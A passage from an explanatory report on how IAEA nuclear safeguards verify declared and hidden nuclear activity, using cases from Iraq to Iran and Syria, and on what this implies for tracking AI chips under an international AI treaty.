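This equipment works best where material sits still or passes through a few openings. In a reprocessing plant, cameras can watch the spent fuel pool and the route to the machine that chops up the fuel, and seals can protect tanks of plutonium solution. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals cannot cover the pipes, pumps and valves that make up much of the plant. They consider the equipment a useful addition but no substitute for better accounting. That seems right for the slow removal of small amounts inside the process area, though the gap in coverage matters less if a thief has to carry the plutonium out through a monitored exit.

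### Dust and blueprints

The methods described so far compare declared material with actual material. A state could also misuse a declared plant, for example by enriching uranium beyond the permitted level without recording the product. Inspectors look for this by wiping surfaces with cotton cloth.

The cloth comes in a kit assembled in a clean room. Inspectors work in pairs, one handling the cloth and the other assisting. They first wipe their own hands and clothes to test for contamination. In the laboratory, technicians can dissolve the whole sample to measure its average composition, or search for individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. To find particles that contain uranium-235 or plutonium-239, they can place the dust on a detector and expose it to neutrons. The nuclei split and leave tracks, which technicians make visible by etching. A mass spectrometer then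 measures the isotopes in each particle.

A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that declares enrichment to only 5 percent would require an explanation, even if the operator's books balanced. Particle analysis can also detect traces that bulk analysis might miss in a large amount of ordinary dust. However, analyzing swipes takes days or weeks, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. Swipes also cannot measure how much material a plant has produced, and the dust they collect may have arrived on equipment from somewhere else. The IAEA takes early samples at each site as a baseline and asks the state about anything that doesn't fit its declarations.

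Inspectors also need to know what a plant can do. A state must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and more detail as the project advances. Inspectors then check that the finished building matches the plans and return periodically to look for changes. The IAEA has the right to continue these checks until it has confirmed that the plant is no longer usable. Design information also helps the IAEA decide where to measure flows of nuclear material and place cameras.

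Commercial secrecy can limit inspectors' access. In 2004 inspectors found large parts of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings. Brazil, which wanted to protect its technology, agreed on access with the IAEA later that year. At centrifuge plants that enrich uranium to 5 percent or less, the IAEA's standard compromise is that inspectors work mostly outside the centrifuge halls but may enter them at short notice a limited number of times.

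Designers can make safeguards easier to apply by planning for cameras and measurement points before construction begins. *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026), an article by an IAEA safeguards evaluator, describes a training day on applying safeguards to new reactor designs. Kuperman and colleagues support such early planning but doubt that it will achieve much without better instruments and some resolution of companies' worries about trade secrets.

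### Access beyond the declared plants

Routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 take place at agreed points inside declared facilities. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for places with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week elsewhere, but it may make some visits unannounced. The agreement also limits routine inspection to 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor and 30 × √L for a large plutonium plant, where L is the larger of the plant's stock and annual flow in kilograms. The 8-tonne plant could receive up to about 2,700 inspector-days a year, enough for seven inspectors every day.

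If the IAEA considers the information from a state inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared. It must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement for the additional access. If the state refuses, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board can declare that action is "essential and urgent", but inspectors cannot force their way in.

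The Additional Protocol makes access to undeclared places more routine. The IAEA approved the model text in May 1997, after discovering that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more than its nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* says the coverage runs from uranium mining to nuclear waste. The state's reports must include its research on the fuel cycle, its manufacture and export of specialised equipment, and a description of every building on a nuclear site.

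Inspectors use this information to decide where to look. They can visit any place on a nuclear site to confirm that nothing undeclared is there, and other locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They may look around, take swipes, use radiation detectors and examine certain records. The state can arrange managed access, for example by shielding commercially sensitive equipment from view, as long as inspectors can still resolve their question.

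These powers have limits. The protocol bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose its visits. The agency used this type of access 149 times in 2019, out of almost 3,000 verification activities (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*). It needs separate approval from the Board to take samples across a wide area in search of an unknown plant. The protocol is also voluntary. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to IAEA figures reposted by Energy Jobline (2025).

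### Judging the state as a whole

The IAEA once inspected all plants of the same type with similar intensity, whatever country they were in. It now draws up a separate plan for each state. Analysts start by listing the plausible ways the state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material in metal form. For example, the state might divert spent fuel from a declared reactor, extract the plutonium in a declared plant without reporting it, and turn it into metal at a secret location. The analysts consider the state's technical abilities but are not supposed to guess its intentions. They then choose inspections and other checks that could reveal steps along each path.

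The IAEA evaluates a state by combining the state's declarations and the inspectors' findings with other information, such as satellite images, trade data and reports from other governments. If the state has an Additional Protocol and the agency finds no sign of diversion, misuse of declared plants or undeclared activity, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. In 2024 the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 61 others. For 31 states without a protocol, it concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful use. Some states with very little nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that severely limits verification, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them.

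A state that receives the broader conclusion may get fewer inspections at some of its declared plants. The reasoning is that diverted spent fuel or low-enriched uranium is of little use without a secret plant to process it, and the IAEA has found no sign of one. Kuperman and colleagues object that this holds only if the IAEA can find every secret plant and the state doesn't send the material abroad for processing. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center also warns against neglecting basic accounting at declared facilities.

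The objection is strongest for plants that handle separated plutonium, which a state could turn into bomb components within weeks using only a small workshop. The exchange is more reasonable for spent fuel, because the remaining steps take months and require a reprocessing plant. But nobody can calculate how often the IAEA would miss a secret plant, whereas an inspector can calculate how often a material balance or a random sample will miss a diversion.

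### The size of the inspectorate

The IAEA's safeguards department had about 870 staff in 2022, including about 275 inspectors who regularly visited facilities, according to the agency's *Safeguards* (2022). The department was responsible for 230,754 significant quantities of nuclear material that year, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*. The most recent activity figures, for 2025, come from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which summarised a video shown at the symposium. The table also includes the latest available numbers for facilities and field days from IAEA publications.

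| | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and other verification visits | Nearly 3,000, in 191 states | 2025 |
| Facilities and other locations | More than 1,300 | 2024 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | 2023 |
| Seals verified | More than 24,000 | 2025 |
| Surveillance cameras | Nearly 1,400 | 2025 |
| Samples collected | Nearly 1,000 | 2025 |
| Commercial satellite images | More than 2,800 | 2025 |

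This averages a little more than two visits and about ten days a year per location, including travel and rest. The effort is uneven because a large plutonium plant needs far more attention than a research reactor with little fuel.

The IAEA has made about 3,000 visits a year since at least 2019, although it reports that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards keep growing. The number of satellite images rose by more than half between 2023 and 2025. In a booklet with figures for 2018, the IAEA said that funding "has not kept pace" with demand and that it has to work more efficiently, including by making greater use of new technology.

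## What have IAEA safeguards caught, and what have they missed?

No state is known to have diverted a bomb's worth of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. But Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built secret nuclear facilities, unnoticed by the inspectors who were visiting their declared ones. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) draws both conclusions from a review of the history of nuclear verification.

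The table also includes North Korea, where inspectors themselves caught a false declaration, and South Africa, which built its bombs before it accepted safeguards on all its material. The last column gives the time from the start of the hidden work to its exposure.

| Case | What the state hid | Evidence that exposed it | Who supplied the evidence | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment with electromagnets | A defector's account, satellite images, photographs of the equipment | Defector, US intelligence, inspectors with special post-war powers | About 9 years |
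| North Korea | Extra rounds of plutonium separation | Isotopes in samples, then satellite images of waste sites | Inspectors, then US intelligence | About 3 years |
| South Africa | Six bombs and the uranium in them | The president's announcement, plant records | The government | About 15 years |
| Iran, Natanz | Centrifuge plant | Satellite images, purchasing data | Foreign intelligence, then an opposition group | About 2 years |
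| Iran, Fordow | Second centrifuge plant, inside a mountain | Intelligence reports, Iran's own letter | Foreign intelligence, then Iran | 2 to 3 years |
| Libya | Centrifuge programme | Seized cargo, Libya's admission | US and British intelligence, then Libya | About 8 years |
| Syria | Reactor and fuel plant | Photographs and satellite images | Israeli and US intelligence | About 6 years |

### Iraq before 1991

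Iraq had a safeguards agreement from 1972. About twice a year, inspectors checked the research reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and accounted for all of it. In 1982 Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium by separating its isotopes with large magnets, a method from the American bomb project of the 1940s. Iraqi engineers developed the equipment in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had no routine right to enter, and installed it in a production plant at Tarmiya.

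Western intelligence agencies missed most of this too. They were watching for imports of centrifuge parts, and nobody expected a state to revive a method that the United States had abandoned as wasteful.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country. In mid-1991 a defector described the magnets to US officials, and the United States passed on satellite images of the places where Iraq had moved them. On 28 June inspectors arrived at a military base as trucks carrying the equipment were leaving. They photographed the cargo while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and in September inspectors seized documents on weapon design.

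Iraq also came closer than any other country, as far as is known, to diverting a large amount of safeguarded material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it planned to take highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb. According to Baker, it dropped the plan when coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. The outside world learned of the plan only in 1995, after the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected. Routine inspections would probably have revealed the missing fuel eventually, but a government racing to finish one bomb before a war may not care if inspectors find out a few months later.

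### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. In its first declaration, the country said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single run in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the equipment for traces.

The samples contained a natural clock. One plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock restarts at zero each time a plant purifies plutonium. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 atoms is approximately

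2^(t/14.3) − 1

That gives 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, every sample should have had about the same ratio. The laboratories found several ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium, so North Korea must have had plutonium or waste that it had not shown.

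This is the clearest success in the history of safeguards. The IAEA could prove a declaration false a few months after the first inspection, with only the access an ordinary agreement allowed. But inspectors could not tell from the samples whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms. To find out, they needed to examine more waste, and US satellite images pointed to two places where North Korea might have buried or concealed it.

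In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The reactor's fuel rods could still have revealed its operating history, but in 1994 North Korea unloaded them without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed. US intelligence estimated that the country might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but the IAEA never established the true amount.

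North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Outsiders did not know for certain that it had a working enrichment plant until 2010, when it showed one to visiting American scientists.

### South Africa and Libya

Inspectors have been more successful at reconstructing the past when a government wanted them to. South Africa built six bombs between the late 1970s and 1989, while it was outside the treaty and did not have to open its enrichment plant. It dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The IAEA then had to check whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

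That was a material balance covering more than a decade. Inspectors used the plant's daily operating records to estimate how much uranium-235 had gone in, then compared this with the amount in the product and the leftover depleted uranium. The first calculations showed discrepancies. Further work on the records and the depleted uranium reduced them, and the IAEA concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

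President de Klerk revealed the bombs only in March 1993, a year and a half after inspections began. He then invited inspectors to visit any site they had a reason to see. They interviewed staff and watched workers fill in two shafts that South Africa had drilled for underground tests. The government had destroyed many weapon documents before it joined the treaty, so the inspectors could check the uranium more thoroughly than the history of the weapons. Even with full cooperation, they couldn't rule out a small amount of undeclared uranium, because of uncertainties in the plant's records.

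Libya accepted safeguards in 1980. In 1995 it decided to revive its nuclear work, and later bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology to several countries. US and British intelligence services had infiltrated the network. In October 2003, while Libya was already negotiating secretly with both governments, they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to an Italian port. Libya renounced the programme in December, and the IAEA learned of it at about the same time as the public.

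The inspectors then found that Libya had also broken the rules at a site they knew well, and that routine inspections had missed the violations. During the 1980s, scientists at the Tajura research centre had irradiated small uranium samples in a safeguarded reactor and separated tiny amounts of plutonium from some of them.

### Syria's reactor

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in Deir el-Zour province, in about 2001, with North Korean help. Syria never told the IAEA about it. Israel discovered the reactor and destroyed it in September 2007, shortly before it was ready to operate. The United States gave the IAEA its evidence in April 2008, seven months after the attack, when nothing was left standing to inspect.

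Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed natural uranium. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It refused further access to the site and to three related places that foreign intelligence agencies had identified. According to Baker, the IAEA still caught Syria in a contradiction. Syria said it had bought a material to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor, and its Board found Syria in breach of its obligations.

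The case then stalled for more than a decade, until Syria let inspectors take samples at three related locations in 2024, in the last months of Bashar al-Assad's government. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that samples from one location contained many uranium particles, some of them consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into oxide. The government that replaced Assad promised unrestricted access in 2025.

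The largest discovery came from Syria itself, whose new government told the agency about a store of undeclared material in a letter of 17 July 2026, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors went there in August and found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in finished fuel rods. That is about the right amount to fill a reactor like the one at Yongbyon, which Al Kibar resembled. The whole store contained about 520 kilograms of uranium-235, or roughly seven significant quantities.

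Excavation at Al Kibar also uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA judged consistent with a reactor (ABC News, *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad*, 2026). The agency confirmed that Syria had also had a fuel fabrication plant. IAEA director Rafael Grossi said that a reactor of this type could quickly have produced material for weapons (The Jerusalem Post). The Board closed the case on 9 September (Topçular, *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*, 2026).

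The fuel therefore stayed out of the inspectors' reach for almost 19 years after the air strike. Intelligence agencies may have found it earlier. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) says that Israel and the United States had spent two years closely monitoring Site 99, where Israeli officials believed Assad had stored material for the reactor. Site 99 is probably the place Syria disclosed, although Ynet notes that accounts of the IAEA's report do not say so explicitly. A US official had said the material there included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. The inspectors reported metal and fuel rods, which are much later stages in producing plutonium.

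### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Jeffrey Lewis's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) argues that US intelligence had already found Natanz, though many accounts credit the group with the discovery. It cites a December 2002 report that American analysts had been studying the site for about a year, using satellite images and information on Iran's purchases, and had given the IAEA its coordinates about six months earlier, which would be around June, before the group's announcement.

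Lewis adds that the group described Natanz as a fuel production plant, which suggests the group was passing on second-hand information. In December 2002 a private institute in Washington published satellite images and correctly identified a probable centrifuge plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports a widespread belief that the group's evidence came from Israeli intelligence. The source remains secret, but none of these accounts credits the IAEA.

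The inspectors did uncover much of what Iran had done before Natanz. Iran had worked on centrifuges since 1985 and at first denied testing any with uranium. In 2003 inspectors asked to take swipe samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed them for months and renovated the building, but the swipes still showed enriched uranium. Iran then admitted to the tests. Much of the highly enriched uranium in the samples turned out to have arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan, as Iran claimed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after more than three years of investigation.

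Iran disclosed Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, in a letter to the IAEA in September 2009. Days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching it. Baker cites a report that Iran sent the letter only after realising that the three countries knew about the plant.

When construction began at Fordow mattered legally. In 2003 Iran had agreed to report new facilities as soon as it decided to build them, and in 2007 it said it no longer accepted this rule. US officials maintained that work at Fordow had started before Iran's withdrawal. Common Dreams (2009) objected that a US intelligence estimate from November 2007 did not fit that account. The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the rule on its own, so Iran should have declared the plant in either case.

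Once Iran had declared Fordow, inspectors monitored it effectively. In January 2023 they arrived unannounced and found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Swipes taken at about the same time contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, though Iran had declared enrichment to only 60 percent at the plant. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA found no accumulated stock at the higher level. The IAEA had noticed the changed connections within days, whereas Fordow itself had stayed secret for years.

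The agency also followed leads to older sites. In 2018 Israeli agents removed an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse, and Israel gave the IAEA information from it. Baker says inspectors gained access to three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all of them. Iran said that one location had been inactive during a certain period, but the agency's satellite images showed activity there at that time. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, largely because Iran had never adequately explained such findings.

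### Iran's uranium since 2021

Under a nuclear deal with six major powers and the European Union, Iran accepted the most intensive monitoring that any state has agreed to in peacetime. From 2016 the IAEA monitored Iran's uranium mines, enrichment plants and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra measures. Cameras in the workshops kept recording, but Iran withheld the data, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras.

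Inspectors continued to visit Iran's enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, so the accounts for declared material stayed reliable. But they could no longer keep a continuous record of how many centrifuges and key components Iran was making, and the IAEA has said that it cannot recover the missing information. Inspectors therefore cannot use production figures to work out whether Iran has moved centrifuges to a secret plant built since then.

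The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At that level, one significant quantity (25 kilograms of uranium-235) takes about 41.7 kilograms of uranium, so the stock amounted to

440.9 / 41.7 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. Iran had told the IAEA on the first day of the attacks that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. The material's containers are small enough to fit in a car, so Iran may have moved some of them before or after the strikes. Others may be in blocked tunnels.

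Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the inspectors left the country. They later returned to facilities that the strikes had not damaged, such as the power reactor at Bushehr, and had made about a dozen visits by November, but none to the three bombed sites. The IAEA reported that month that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at those sites and that checking it was long overdue. The agency normally aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not done so there for five months.

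Iran and the IAEA signed a new inspection arrangement in Cairo in September 2025, but it did not restore access to the damaged plants, and Iran declared it void in November. On 1 September 2026, Ynet reports, the agency said it still could not resolve its questions about undeclared nuclear sites in Iran. Syria's cooperation allowed the agency to settle a much older case the same day.

Inspectors could re-establish how much uranium Iran has, if Iran let them, by weighing the containers and measuring the enrichment. If all 440.9 kilograms were there, the gap in the record would matter little. But if 50 kilograms were missing, Iran could say the bombing had destroyed or scattered it, and inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise. The centrifuge records are worse, because nobody outside Iran has a reliable total to check a count against.

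### Inspectors and tips

These histories support the common view that safeguards work well at declared sites but depend on outside information to find hidden ones. Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, and it found none of those facilities mainly through its ordinary procedures. Tips from intelligence agencies wholly or mainly prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the IAEA was using powers it gained after the country's military defeat. The experts Baker cites, including Australia's safeguards office and a former head of the Carnegie Endowment's non-proliferation project, also give intelligence agencies a central role.

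North Korea fits the pattern less well than this count suggests. The IAEA's own samples exposed the country's false declaration before US information led the agency to the two suspected waste sites. Inspectors can detect hidden work when it leaves evidence in a place they are allowed to visit.

Safeguards have also missed secret work at declared sites. Besides the experiments at Tajura, inspectors missed Iraq's separation of a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha and South Korean scientists' enrichment of a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. South Korea reported the enrichment in 2004, after its Additional Protocol had come into force. The amounts were thousands of times too small for a bomb, and safeguards were not designed to detect them, but these cases show that inspectors can visit a site and miss an experiment nearby.

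There is less evidence about large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that 206 kilograms of plutonium, or about 26 significant quantities, were unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant after 25 years of operation. It later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms by revising its estimates of how much plutonium the spent fuel had originally contained and how much had gone into waste. Nobody has produced evidence of a theft, but the absence of known diversions at such a plant is weak evidence of how well the accounts would have revealed one.

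Inspectors need tips from intelligence agencies because they are few and have limited rights to look around, whereas the agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and track purchases worldwide. Baker compares the combination to pooled medical testing, in which a cheap test narrows down the candidates for an accurate one. The inspectors also add credibility, because many governments would dismiss an accusation that rested only on secret American or Israeli evidence.

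In 2002 and 2003 the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq, visited the suspected sites and found no sign of a revival. They concluded that documents about an alleged uranium purchase from Niger were forged, and that a shipment of aluminium tubes was probably meant for rockets. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991.

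Intelligence agencies also choose what to pass on. Israel and the United States did not tell the IAEA about Al Kibar until after the bombing. When the United States learned in the 1970s that South Korea was pursuing a bomb, it stopped the programme by privately pressuring its ally. The tips that started the best-known investigations came mostly from the United States, Israel and their partners, and were about their adversaries. An AI ban would have to bind the United States and China themselves, so its inspectors would need each government to report on the other. They would also need some way to hear about violations by countries that neither government wanted to expose.

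### Missing cases

The table can't be used to work out how often safeguards fail, because it includes only hidden programmes that were discovered. The long delays in discovering them suggest that others could still be hidden. Iraq's secrets came out fully after it lost a war, and Syria's after a change of government, while Libya and South Africa gave up their programmes voluntarily. Without those events, fewer programmes would be known and the IAEA's record would look better.

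A completed arsenal is harder to hide than a research programme. Baker notes that no state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while party to the treaty, and the seismic network would probably detect a test of an ordinary-sized bomb. But South Africa kept six bombs secret for years without a confirmed test.

The Additional Protocol was supposed to correct the weakness that Iraq exposed, and its record looks perfect. Baker finds only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, and the IAEA did detect undeclared activity there. One case is very little to go on. If a system misses a share m of violations, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect record at least one time in twenty is

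m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For one case this is 95 percent. For ten it would still be 26 percent, and getting it down to 5 percent would take 59 detections without a miss. Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that every violation eventually becomes known.

Deterred programmes are also missing from the record, and they would count in the IAEA's favour. A government that considered diverting plutonium but decided that inspectors would notice has no reason to announce it. The choices of states that did cheat offer some indirect evidence of deterrence. Iraq had highly enriched fuel under safeguards for years, but it spent far more on a separate enrichment programme and turned to the fuel only when war was likely. Iran built Fordow in a mountain even though it already had a much larger declared plant at Natanz.

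Iraq and Iran may have had other reasons to build secret plants. Iraq's inspected fuel was enough for one bomb at most, and a government that wants an arsenal needs to produce its own material. Iran also had reason to fear air strikes on Natanz. But secret plants cost more and take longer to build than misusing existing ones, and they leave more evidence for informants to report and satellites to detect. If safeguards push a state to build secret plants, they slow its cheating even when inspectors find nothing.

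## Could AI chips be accounted for like nuclear material?

Nuclear safeguards depend on a material that every bomb needs. Proposals for limiting AI usually give that role to AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run their models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the strategic importance of these chips to that of uranium. It proposes that states monitor shipments, keep inventories and build location features into the chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states. These methods would have to do more under a ban on advanced AI, because the ban would also have to cover the chips of the United States and China.

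Training a large model also takes data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and cooling water. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares these inputs by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. Data and algorithms take up almost none, researchers can do many other kinds of work, and power stations and water mains also serve other users. High-end chips rate well on both measures, since large numbers of them have few other uses and need big buildings with a lot of power.

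### A narrow supply chain

Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the bottlenecks in manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor.

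Uranium's supply chain has no bottleneck comparable to the one in AI chip production. Baker notes that uranium's sources, the equipment for processing it and the facilities that use it are all relatively dispersed. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment such as ASML's machines could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

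The concentration of chip production in Taiwan creates a diplomatic problem, but nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for handling it. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip plants. They acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. Inspectors would need access to Chinese plants too, and production will become less concentrated as more countries learn to make advanced chips.

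### How many chips matter

The number of chips that inspectors need to account for depends on what the ban forbids. One draft treaty comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all intellectual tasks. The treaty limits the computation used in a training run, the process that produces or improves a model. It measures computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), or single steps of arithmetic.

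| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No reporting or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

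The draft measures stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, so that each chip counts in proportion to its speed. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Chips in different buildings count as one group if a fast enough network connects them or if they work on the same task.

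Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 chips by calculating how long a small group of chips would take to reach the draft's training limits. They assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, half its maximum speed with 8-bit numbers. Sixteen of them would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But they would need only about 73 days to reach 10^23, the draft's limit on further training of existing models, so their owner could break that limit without having to declare a chip. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need more study, and say the threshold might have to fall to eight.

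If a treaty limited only how many chips each country could own, chip accounting would be nearly enough to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would not need to know what the chips were computing. The MIRI draft limits training, so it requires both chip accounting and checks on what the chips compute.

### A register from factory to scrapyard

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to register its chip clusters, giving the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, because someone might repair it.

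For new chips, monitoring would begin in the factory and continue through packaging, testing and assembly until the chips reached a declared data centre. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Baker lists the ways a state could get chips past such a register and identifies a check for each, most of them borrowed from nuclear inspections.

| Way to hide chips | Possible checks |
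|---|---|
| Report fewer chips than a factory made | Counters on production machines, records of materials bought, searches at the factory gate |
| Run undeclared machines in a declared factory | Inspections, comparison of the building with its plans |
| Build a secret factory | Suppliers' sales records, intelligence, short-notice inspections |
| Remove chips from a data centre or warehouse | Random checks of serial numbers, cameras |
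| Divert chips during transport | Cameras on the journey, random checks on arrival |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors or cameras at the destruction site |

For the random check, an inspector picks serial numbers from the register and asks the operator to produce those chips. An operator who couldn't find one might claim to have just shipped it elsewhere, so Baker suggests requiring chips to stay at a site for a minimum time. Inspectors would also look for unregistered chips. They could count the chips in the server rooms, check that other rooms contain none, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips out before inspectors reach them.

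Cameras and seals would cover the time between inspectors' visits, as they do at nuclear sites. Seals are less convenient in a data centre than on a container of plutonium, since technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts. Each repair would leave a gap in the record of a chip's whereabouts unless an inspector or a camera followed the chip.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and considers several of them highly reliable. The nuclear record supports that judgment for methods such as item counting and perimeter monitoring. But nobody has tried all the layers together on chips, and a government that controls the factory, the transport company and the data centre could attack several layers at once.

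### Chips that report their location

Chips could also provide evidence of their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies to a server after 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, or about 1,000 kilometres if the signal travelled through optical fibre. Replies to several servers narrow the area. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Governments may find the method easier to accept because it gives only a rough location and doesn't require inspectors to enter the building.

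This scheme could be defeated by extracting the chip's key and installing it in an ordinary computer at the declared site, which would answer the servers while the real chip was used elsewhere. H100s already contain a suitable key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable state. They estimate that chips with better protection are at least two years away. A separate secure processor, sealed in with the chip in a case that disables it if anyone tampers, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installing it requires physical access to the chips, so someone would have to find them first.

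Software updates could add location reporting to existing chips more quickly. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could decline them, and treat such updates as a supplement that would work mainly against private individuals and companies. US legislators have been interested in using location checks to enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, called for location verification on controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. A check that stops a smuggler may fail against a government with its own chip laboratories. Baker and colleagues say many of the hardware technologies for verifying an AI treaty have yet to be built or stress-tested.

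### Counting by sample

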